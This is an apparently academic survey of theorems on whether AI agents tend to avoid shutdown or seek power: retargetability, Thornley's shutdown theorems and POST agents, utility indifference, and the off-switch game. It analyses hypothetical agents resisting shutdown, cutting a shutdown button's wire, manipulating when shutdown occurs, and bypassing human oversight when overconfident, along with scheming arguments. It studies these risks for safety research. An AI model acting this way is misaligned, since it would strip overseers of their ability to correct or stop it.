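The shutdown example has four long-run outcomes, and the agent has to stay on to reach three of them. An agent that chooses among them by a symmetric rule therefore stays on 3/4 of the time on average, the same as an optimal agent.

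Behaviour differs greatly between individual goals, which the average doesn't show. For example, an optimal agent always shuts down if its goal gives 0.9 to Off and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the other three outcomes. A Boltzmann agent with the same goal shuts down 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 37% of the time at a temperature of 1. Random error pulls every agent's chance of staying on towards the 3/4 average. This makes an agent less likely to stay on when its goal favours staying on, but also less likely to shut down when its designers have successfully given it a goal that favours shutdown.

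### Retargetability and the counting theorem

Turner and Tadepalli trace these results to a property they call *retargetability*. A way of choosing is *simply retargetable* from death to survival if a single rearrangement of the values, such as swapping the values of death and the cherry, turns every utility function that makes death more likely into one that makes survival more likely. The rearrangement matches each function that favours death with its own function that favours survival, as in the proof for optimal agents.

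A way of choosing is *n-fold retargetable* if n rearrangements each turn functions that favour death into functions that favour survival. The rearranged functions must be among those the agent could have, and two different rearrangements must never produce the same function, even when applied to different functions. By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many functions that favour survival as functions that favour death.

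The proof extends the counting argument used for optimal agents. If 100 functions in an orbit favour death and the agent is threefold retargetable, each of the three rearrangements produces 100 functions that favour survival. None of the 300 appears twice, so at least 300 functions favour survival. This settles the question that the 2021 paper left open, by showing that a million such rearrangements guarantee a majority of at least a million to one among the functions that aren't tied.

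The condition about duplicates is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule under which three of the six functions in an orbit favour death. Swapping death with either the cherry or the apple turns all three into functions that favour survival. But both swaps produce the same three functions, so the split is 3 to 3 instead of the 4 to 2 that swaps without duplicates would guarantee.

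The thing being rearranged doesn't have to be a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, an agent has a setting from 1 to 6, and it dies at 1 and survives at every other number. Swapping 1 with any other number turns the fatal setting into a safe one. Although the setting doesn't represent a goal, the theorem applies to this agent just as it does to a maximizer.

Theorem A.13 gives a more convenient test for any agent that has a utility function and whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options and the number of options. This even includes an agent that accepts only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1. If the options that involve survival contain n separate copies of those that involve death, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged, then survival is again favored by at least n to 1. The theorem doesn't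 cover agents whose preferences fit no single utility function.

### Where the theorem stops

An agent that always picks death is not retargetable, because rearranging its utilities does not change what it does. Ngo's rule-follower, which has learned never to touch its off switch, is a more realistic example. An agent trained only to copy what people do may be another, if it never uses a utility function to choose.

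However, calling an agent "retargetable" from shutdown to survival doesn't imply that anyone could redirect it. An agent that always picks survival meets the formal definition trivially, because it has no functions favouring shutdown that need rearranging. An agent that chooses at random meets it for the same reason.

Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers depends heavily on treating outcomes symmetrically. Their proof requires the quantilizer to start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely before the agent considers its utilities. They conjecture that the result also holds for other starting distributions, as long as each option in the larger set is at least as likely as each option in the smaller one. But a designer who wants a safe quantilizer would start from a distribution that already favours safe options.

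Suppose the starting distribution gives shutdown a probability of 90% and two other outcomes 5% each, and the agent samples from the top half. When shutdown has the highest utility, it fills the whole top half, so the agent always shuts down. When shutdown ranks second, the best outcome takes up 5 of the top 50 percentage points, so the agent shuts down 90% of the time. Even when shutdown ranks last, the agent shuts down 80% of the time. If designers give a quantilizer this starting distribution, it favours shutdown however the utilities are arranged, so counting outcomes doesn't help predict its behaviour.

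The theorem can also fail for an optimal agent with imperfect control over results. Suppose a Pac-Man player can escape the ghost by two routes. One leads to the cherry 70% of the time and the apple 30% of the time, and the other reverses these odds. Six functions assign the values 10, 9 and 0 to the cherry, the apple and death. If death is worth 9, the better route has an expected value of only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent prefers to die. Death is also optimal when it is worth 10, which makes it optimal for four of the six functions. The agent still has two ways to survive and only one way to die, but the theorem fails because dying has a certain outcome and neither route does.

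### A robust theorem or a fact about counting

On one reading, these results are a robust theorem of the kind Weisberg described. Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers are very different models of choice, yet the same result holds for all of them, and Turner and Tadepalli identify the common structure that produces it. Staying on makes more outcomes reachable, and the agent chooses among them based on the utilities assigned to them. The result fails for agents that lack this structure, such as the one that always picks death. If this reading is right, critics can't reject this part of the argument for AI risk just because no real system is perfectly rational.

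The theorem can also be read as a fact about counting that has little to do with agents. An agent that picks outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time without wanting anything, and an anti-optimal agent survives as often while pursuing the worst result it can find. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself so that it can keep playing chess, but a random chooser survives for no such reason. The models agree because they all treat outcomes symmetrically and the count weights every arrangement of utilities equally. Adding another symmetric rule to the list therefore adds almost no evidence that real systems will avoid shutdown.

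Turner and Tadepalli partly answer the charge that the result is empty. They point out that picking a random outcome differs from acting at random, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination differs from turning the steering wheel randomly. A driver with a random destination still needs fuel, a working car and a way out of the driveway. The theorem thus relies on a real feature of many environments, that an agent can reach most outcomes only if it stays on.

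Each reading is correct about a different part of the result. The conclusion that most goals favour survival is robust, since it doesn't require optimal choice. It rests almost entirely on the count, so the choice of what to count, and how much weight to give each case, matters more than how rational the agent is. The conclusion about a particular agent is weaker when that agent chooses imperfectly. An optimal agent with a goal that favours staying on is certain to do so, while the imperfect agents in the table may not.

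### Errors at every step

The steering-wheel comparison also shows a kind of failure that the theorem leaves out. A real agent may choose a good outcome and then make a mistake on the way, but the imperfect agents in the table always reach the outcome they choose, even when it is a bad one.

In the shutdown example, an agent that picks one of the four long-run outcomes at random and brings it about shuts down a quarter of the time, while an agent that picks its first action at random, either shutting down or continuing, shuts down half the time.

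The difference becomes much larger over a long plan. If a plan needs 100 correct steps in a row and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Correct steps needed | 99% reliable at each step | 99.9% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Recovery makes a large difference. If the agent is 99% reliable at each step but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do damage, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and it completes the 100-step plan about 90% of the time.

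An agent that knows how unreliable it is has less reason to attempt a long plan. If a failed plan has zero value, a 1% chance of failure at each step lowers the value of a distant reward just as a discount factor of 0.99 does. A 100-step scheme with a reward of 1 is worth about 0.37, so the agent would prefer a safe alternative worth 0.5. If people would shut the agent down after a failed attempt, the scheme is worth even less. An agent that overestimates its reliability may still attempt the scheme, and a failed attempt to gain power can also do harm.

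Step-by-step errors therefore affect the conclusion about avoiding shutdown much less than the one about gaining lasting control over people. Avoiding shutdown may take a single action, such as deleting one line of a script, which an agent that is 99% reliable will nearly always manage. In the shutdown example, an agent that takes the wrong first action 1% of the time continues in 74.5% of cases instead of 75%. Gaining lasting control would presumably take a long series of actions, many of them in situations that other people are trying to change. Repeated shutdown attempts reduce this difference. If an agent has to evade one every day for 100 days and succeeds 99% of the time, its chance of still running at the end is again about 37%.

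Theorem 3.6 can cover an agent that makes errors, but only if the agent's overall behaviour is still retargetable. That becomes doubtful when some outcomes are much harder to reach than others. If an agent always fails before reaching an outcome, raising that outcome's utility won't make the agent reach it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to address this problem. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare and most early mistakes are fatal. They analyzed the game on paper and did not train any agents.

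In one example, a player's first move in a game can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose an agent tries these actions 100 times, exploring 20% of the time and otherwise repeating the best action found so far, and then adopts the action with the highest reward. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most about 0.6%. This learner is fourfold retargetable from "down" to the other actions, so at least four times as many reward functions over actions lead it to learn one of the other four as lead it to learn "down".

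Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down the ladder. Most reward functions over actions lead the agent to do something else and die, while most reward functions over later outcomes lead it to go down the ladder and live. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetability over actions is less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over outcomes.

They then consider an agent rewarded for what is on the screen at step 1,000. The agent can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room than by staying, because leaving gives access to new rooms, items and scores. If the agent picks the best final screen, reward functions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by roughly the ratio of these two numbers of screens.

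Developers rarely write a separate reward for every possible screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward with only four adjustable numbers, one for each type of item. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If an optimal agent stays because the key is worth the most, swapping the key's value with that of any other item makes it leave. So when all four values are positive, at least three times as many arrangements of them lead an optimal agent to leave as to stay.

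A learning algorithm has to find the other rooms before their contents can affect what it does. DQN, an influential early method for learning Atari games, never leaves the first room, so no choice of item values can make it fetch a sword. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find the sword. If it stays with the key because keys are worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave the room for the sword. Go-Explore, a method that remembers promising places and returns to them, can explore much more of the temple, so it should be even more retargetable.

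Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. Developers want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks, and a method that can do this can also direct the agent to many different outcomes. In 2022 they attributed the lack of danger from existing agents to limited ability, since an agent can't protect itself from its designers if it can't learn the necessary sequence of actions. If they are right, the protection that step-by-step errors provide will shrink as training improves.

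The game supports only part of this speculation. It shows why an algorithm that can't explore isn't retargetable, but an algorithm that explores well could still have strong habits that changes in reward don't overcome. Leaving a room to get a sword is also very different from taking power from people. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results would not be worrying, including an AI that shares human interests and an AI whose choices aren't retargetable. Their example of harmless self-preservation is a robot mapmaker whose owners want it to avoid being deactivated.

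### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that both sets of theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with human ones. He also estimated a chance of about 70% that, unless the field changed course, misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, though he didn't claim to make the full case for that figure.

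This reasoning is weakest where it moves from most possible goals to a particular agent. Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems are "designer-neutral" because they assume little about the people who build AI systems. In his view, a result about all rearrangements of a goal shows at most that designers need some judgment.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad sharpens the objection with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three of his four options would be crimes, and three-quarters of the ways to rearrange his values among the options would make a crime the best choice. Yet the extra options would make him no more likely to commit a crime, because nothing in his upbringing or psychology makes him likely to have the rearranged values. The objection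 applies directly to Theorem 3.6, since adding bad outcomes raises n without necessarily making any of them more likely.

The theorem counts all rearrangements equally, although some are easier to produce by accident than others. A defender can point out that changing one sign in a robot's reward function can turn a reward for moving right into a reward for moving left, but this shows only that one particular rearrangement is easy. To turn the count into a forecast, we would need to know which mistakes developers tend to make and which ones they tend to catch.

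Thorstad's "Dreamland" example raises a problem with how outcomes are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. In the shutdown example, replacing Off with nine sleeping states would reduce the share of goals that favour continuing from 3/4 to 3/12. Either developers can make agents safe by adding enough sleeping states, or a sensible agent would value those states about equally and they should not have been counted separately.

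The second answer seems right. If the nine sleeping states always have the same reward, they count as one and the share returns to 3/4. But the same reasoning applies to A, B and C. If an agent's goal gives all three the same reward, they also count as one, and only half of such goals favour continuing. The size of the majority depends on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, and the theorem takes these as given.

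By 2023, Turner had called his post on the earlier result irrelevant in practice. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gave the 2021 and 2022 papers as his two examples. He said the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. In his view, reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A footnote in the 2022 paper already noted that it used reward functions loosely to describe what trained agents want.

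The essay mainly criticizes a different counting argument, about "scheming" AI systems that pretend to share human aims while pursuing their own. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Turner quotes a reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Suppose a network has learned the correct answers to five out of ten yes-or-no questions. Only one of the 32 ways to answer the remaining five is completely correct, so by counting we would expect the network to fail. Real networks often generalize well, because training favours some patterns over others. In one experiment Belrose and Pope cite, a network trained on some four-digit addition problems learned to solve others, although almost all the functions that fit its training data would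 get them wrong.

This reply doesn't refute Theorem 3.6. The argument about scheming counts the possible results of training, whereas the theorem, when applied to training, counts the reward functions that developers might use. Any bias the training method has toward some patterns is already part of the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. If that rule is retargetable despite this bias, most rewards in each orbit still favour the larger set of outcomes. The reply does show that we can't assume retargetability just because one set of outcomes is larger. Thorstad's objection about designers also still applies.

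Turner also wrote that he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and his essay excludes systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on varied tasks until it learned to pursue outcomes in general, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. Developers could test the retargetability of such systems directly by training copies of an agent with the rewards for different outcomes swapped, then checking whether each copy pursues the outcome its new rewards favor or keeps the same habits.

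## Agents with incomplete preferences or uncertain goals

Nearly every agent discussed so far, including those that choose noisily, has a utility function that ranks all its options. A real agent may instead leave some options unranked, or be unsure what its goal is. Either can remove the incentive to resist shutdown, even in an agent that is patient, far-sighted and good at carrying out plans.

### Whether capable agents have to be coherent

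According to a well-known argument, capable agents will become expected utility maximizers. If an agent's choices don't fit expected utility maximization, it will sometimes throw away things it values, or others will be able to exploit it. For example, Omohundro's traveller burns fuel driving in circles between three cities. The argument concludes that capable agents will change their choices to avoid such losses.

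The argument usually cites "coherence theorems" for its first step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems cited under that name and found none that supports it. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or regards them as equally good.
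- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, whatever the agent gets otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem does not concern exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies for which some alternative does better in some circumstances and never does worse, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

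Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a *preferential gap* between the two.

A trader could try to profit from this gap. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. They may swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. Thornley points out that the person's preferences allow these trades but don't require them. The person can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that an agent can follow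 this rule without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends Completeness, Transitivity and Independence as requirements of rationality. He holds that an agent's preferences between options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier, but they seem to under Thornley's rule. Thornley later answered that an engineer needs to know only whether such an agent is possible. It is, since an agent can make a plan and stick to it, as Gallow's resolute agent does.

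A commenter on Thornley's essay objected that every theorem has assumptions, and offered their own small coherence theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch from one situation to another. If nobody can pump money out of this agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley replied that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The two agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish AI risk, because someone must first show that the AI will have goals. Tarsney cites both Thornley and Adam Bales as critics of the coherence argument.

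The threat of exploitation therefore gives a capable agent a reason to stop making circular choices, but not much reason to fill in every gap in its preferences.

### Why adjusting the utility function was not enough

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem of designing a *corrigible* agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their conditions for such an agent: it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves.

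One approach keeps the agent an expected utility maximizer but adjusts its utilities. The online post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an agent that follows one goal while its shutdown button is unpressed and another once someone presses it. The agent has a reason to keep people from pressing the button if it expects more utility from the first goal, and a reason to press the button itself if it expects more from the second.

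Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term that always makes shutting down worth as much to the agent as running. If running is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the correction adds 10 when someone presses the button. If the value of running rises to 12, so does the correction. The agent then gains nothing by protecting the button or by pressing it.

Soares and colleagues found that an agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown behaves as if it were certain that nobody will ever press its shutdown button. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working, and it will cut the button's wire if the wire gets in the way of its work.

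The agent also has a reason to *manage the news* by arranging for shutdown to follow bad news but not good news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether its work is worth 20 or 0, and people press the button half the time regardless of the toss. The work is then worth 10 on average when nobody presses the button. If the agent can get someone to press the button exactly when the work is worth 0, this average rises to 20. The correction also rises to 20, so the agent counts a gain of 10 even though its work has not improved.

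### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which assumptions make shutdown difficult in general. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. In this first setting, the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

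Thornley's First Theorem connects what the agent prefers to what it does. If it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, however slightly, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
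- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between equally good gambles.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the results.

Completeness and Independence aren't on this list, so the theorem covers many agents that don't maximize expected utility.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result. The Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. Thornley's example is an agent that prefers to discover more facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. Suppose it regards a short life with 3 facts as exactly as good as a long life with 2. It must then prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life. Each short life can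 therefore be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The Third Theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to prevent shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, as a useful agent probably should. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running for one more step without discovering anything. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts. More patient agents will give up more, but Thornley argues that any impatience makes an agent less useful.

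Unlike the counts of goals by Turner and his co-authors, these theorems apply to any single agent that meets their conditions. But they don't establish whether the agent will prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or not pressed. An agent that prefers a press will try to cause one, which also makes it less useful but is a very different problem from resisting shutdown.

Developers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button. Even an agent that dislikes interfering might do it if it had enough to gain.

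### Ranking outcomes only when shutdown comes at the same time

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up Completeness by having agents hold "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent can prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however many paperclips each contains.

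In the shutdown example, suppose Off ends the agent's life early, while A, B and C are long lives of equal length. The agent ranks A, B and C against one another but not against Off. No goal of this kind strictly favours continuing, so the power-seeking theorem's majority of goals that favour continuing disappears. The agent still isn't safe. It lacks a preference between Off and the long lives, which Thornley defines as a tendency to choose randomly between them, so it would sometimes continue when people wanted it to stop.

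Thornley answers that competent agents won't face such clear-cut choices outside training. Whatever they do, they will assign some probability to early shutdown and some to late shutdown, so they will be choosing between gambles with the same possible shutdown times. He adds a condition called *Neutrality*, which says that an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown won't give up anything to make either more likely. Similarly, if an ice cream seller spins a wheel to pick your flavour and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

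The following case compares a neutral agent with an expected utility maximizer.

| Option | Units if shutdown is early | Units if shutdown is late | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't resist | 5 (50% chance) | 10 (50% chance) | 7.5 |
| Resist | 4 (10% chance) | 9 (90% chance) | 8.5 |

The maximizer resists because 8.5 is more than 7.5. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It doesn't resist, because resisting leaves it with one unit less whether shutdown is early or late. Resisting makes late shutdown more likely, but that doesn't make up for the lost unit, because the agent doesn't prefer a long life to a short one.

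Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent that wants to enrich its user can add $1 to the user's account now, or invest and add $3 later if it is still running. Which option is better depends on whether the agent is shut down before it can add the $3. Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, from further conditions. The agent works out its expected utility for each shutdown time and takes a weighted sum of the results, ignoring how its action changes the odds of each time. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although it may know that it can.

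### When resisting has no cost

The result depends on the assumption that, for each possible shutdown time, resisting shutdown makes the agent do worse at achieving its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because time, energy and computing power used for resistance can't also go towards the goal, but he discusses two kinds of exception.

One risk is that an agent prevents its own shutdown by accident. A paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes installing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

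The other arises when the agent can infer something about its own power from surviving. Suppose the agent in the case above reasons that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful enough to make 12 units instead of 9. Resisting then yields one unit less if shutdown is early but two more if it is late. Neutrality no longer applies, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting by 16 to 15.

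Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. An agent that survives without resisting learns that people are willing to let it work, which also improves its prospects of achieving its goal. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is stronger evidence of power than surviving after an attempt that takes more resources, so the agent would choose the feeble attempt. In his example, the feeble attempt raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. Developers can also make resistance take more resources. Thornley expects these points to hold in typical cases, but they are not part of the proof.

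### Exploitation and pressure to complete preferences

Thornley's rule about options already turned down protects his agents from money pumps that exploit violations of Completeness. But neutral agents also violate Independence, and other money pumps exploit that violation.

Suppose gamble X gives the agent a total of 1 if shutdown is early (80% likely) and 6 if it is late (20%), while gamble Y gives 1 if shutdown is early (20%) and 5 if it is late (80%). A neutral agent prefers X, which is equally good if shutdown is early and better if it is late. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen gamble or a late shutdown with a total of 1. The agent then prefers Y, because Y makes a high total more likely given late shutdown. Its expected total in that case is about 2.8 with Y and 1.8 with X.

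Agents with incomplete preferences may generally have to give up Independence. Lederman proved in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Independence conflicts with another plausible principle. The principle is that an agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman takes this conflict as a reason to look for a new decision theory without Independence.

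Thornley accepts that the threat of exploitation might lead an agent to change its preferences, and that the agent might then resist shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. A neutral agent would also make them in the way that used the fewest resources, probably without hiding them, so people could notice and shut it down.

Neutral agents can also manage the news. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss turns out well. The robot doesn't change the agent's total if shutdown is early, but it raises the average total from 2.5 to 3.3 if shutdown is late, so the agent builds it. If building the robot also lowers the total by 1 in both cases, the totals fall to 1 and 2.3, and the agent doesn't build it. Again, this loss is what keeps the agent from arranging to resist shutdown.

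Training could also make an agent's preferences complete. In a Markov decision process, some optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state. An agent trained to optimality may therefore always pick the same length of life, which by Thornley's definition means that it prefers that length. He proposes lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hiding from the agent which lengths it chose before. The agent can then do best only by choosing at random. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents in this way, and *Towards shutdownable agents* later takes up the proposal.

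An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over the choices Thornley expects it to face in deployment, which reduces the pressure to fill in the remaining gaps in its preferences. But if developers later train it on tasks where running for longer earns more reward, it could still learn to prefer long lives.

### Whether neutral agents stay useful

An agent that ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down can be reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Its chance of running long enough to earn another $100 is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft only $3, but the agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether the agent is shut down early or late.

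Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft, so that stealing is no longer better for either shutdown time. Developers would then need to get only POST right on the first attempt and could correct the agent's other preferences later. This plan assumes that people notice the theft and that the damage before shutdown is tolerable.

A neutral agent can still protect itself from damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot disabled by a car hasn't shut down in this sense. A litter-collecting robot therefore has a reason to wait for traffic, because being hit would lower its utility without changing when it shuts down.

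Thorstad argues that the loss of performance is serious. He discusses a gridworld in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if this lets it collect more coins, but an agent trained to be neutral presses it only some of the time. If the best short game yields 1 coin and the best long game yields 10, a neutral agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5 coins. It still gets a perfect score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could collect in a game of the same length. Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit, since the long game could contain any number of coins.

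Outside training, Thornley's agents shouldn't often know for certain how long each option would keep them running, so they needn't choose at random like this. The loss is then like the one in the theft example. An agent that won't give up anything to keep running won't do so even when its users would want it to, such as when a small precaution would prevent a needless shutdown halfway through a long job. Developers would have to add such precautions to its goals separately.

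### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to want human oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A human who always decides correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the off switch working, because it lets the human correct the robot's mistakes.

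Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. In general, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e, so the robot defers only if e is less than 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Better choice |
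|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | Defer |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Equal |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.85 | Act |

The robot's incentive to defer to the human weakens as it becomes surer of what people want. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident robot will bypass the human in just the cases where oversight matters.

A larger possible loss makes the robot more cautious. If a bad action is worth −10 instead of −1, acting without permission at p = 0.6 has an expected value of −3.4, so the robot won't do it. It defers to the human if the human errs less than about 13% of the time, and otherwise switches itself off.

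### Humans who make mistakes or lack information

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an irrational human as someone who picks the better option with a fixed probability. It proves that, from the robot's position, such a human is equivalent to a rational one whose utility function varies at random.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who is less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability Φ((x − o)/√(2σ²)), where x is the value of the action, o is the value of switching off, σ measures how noisy the human's judgment is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x = 1, o = 0 and σ = 1, the human allows the action about 76% of the time. A robot that knows these values gets 1 by acting and about 0.76 on average by deferring. For a robot without uncertainty, deferring is never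 optimal if the human makes any mistakes. If the human makes none, deferring is as good as the robot's best alternative, but even a small penalty for deferring makes it worse.

A perfectly rational human may also lack information that the robot has, so communication can matter as much as the human's rationality. In an unpublished variant, used here as an illustration, the action is good 40% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when it passes a test whose result only the robot sees. A human who doesn't know the result expects the action to be worth −0.2 and switches the robot off. After a successful test, the robot expects 0.2 from acting and 0 from deferring, so it bypasses the human, even though the human reasoned correctly. If the robot can convince the human that the test succeeded, the human will allow the action, and deferring is worth at least as much as acting.

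*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the instruction in the shutdown problem as part of a message from the human. The machine can block the instruction, cause its own shutdown or do neither. The paper notes that the standard shutdown problem omits the option to defer, which is what gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to accept oversight.

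Thorstad uses a similar point against Thornley's First Theorem, which concerns what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring it.

This can change the maximizer's choice in the earlier case. Suppose the maximizer concludes from a shutdown request that late shutdown would leave it with 2 units if it doesn't resist and 1 if it does, instead of 10 and 9. Not resisting is now worth 3.5 and resisting 1.3, so it doesn't resist.

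This works only if the agent's goal depends on what people want. A paperclip maximizer can learn from a shutdown request that people object to its plans, but the request is no evidence about how many paperclips those plans will make. Thorstad accepts that agents that don't care about human preferences would be a problem, but thinks anyone who expects such agents needs to defend that assumption. He thinks Thornley's argument that full alignment is difficult doesn't show that agents will be indifferent to human preferences, since an agent that doesn't always do what people want can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

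## What the theorems all assume about goals and opportunities

The results so far relax the assumptions that an agent is patient, has fixed goals, chooses perfectly and has complete preferences. They largely keep the assumptions about how likely the agent is to have each possible goal and how easily it can stay switched on or gain power.

| Theorems | What they assume about goals | What they assume about opportunities |
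|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Every rearrangement of a goal counts equally | The agent can reach the relevant final states with certainty |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Every rearrangement of a goal counts equally | In the standard examples, the agent always gets the outcome it picks |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The agent cares little or nothing about the region it takes from | Taking resources repays what it uses up |
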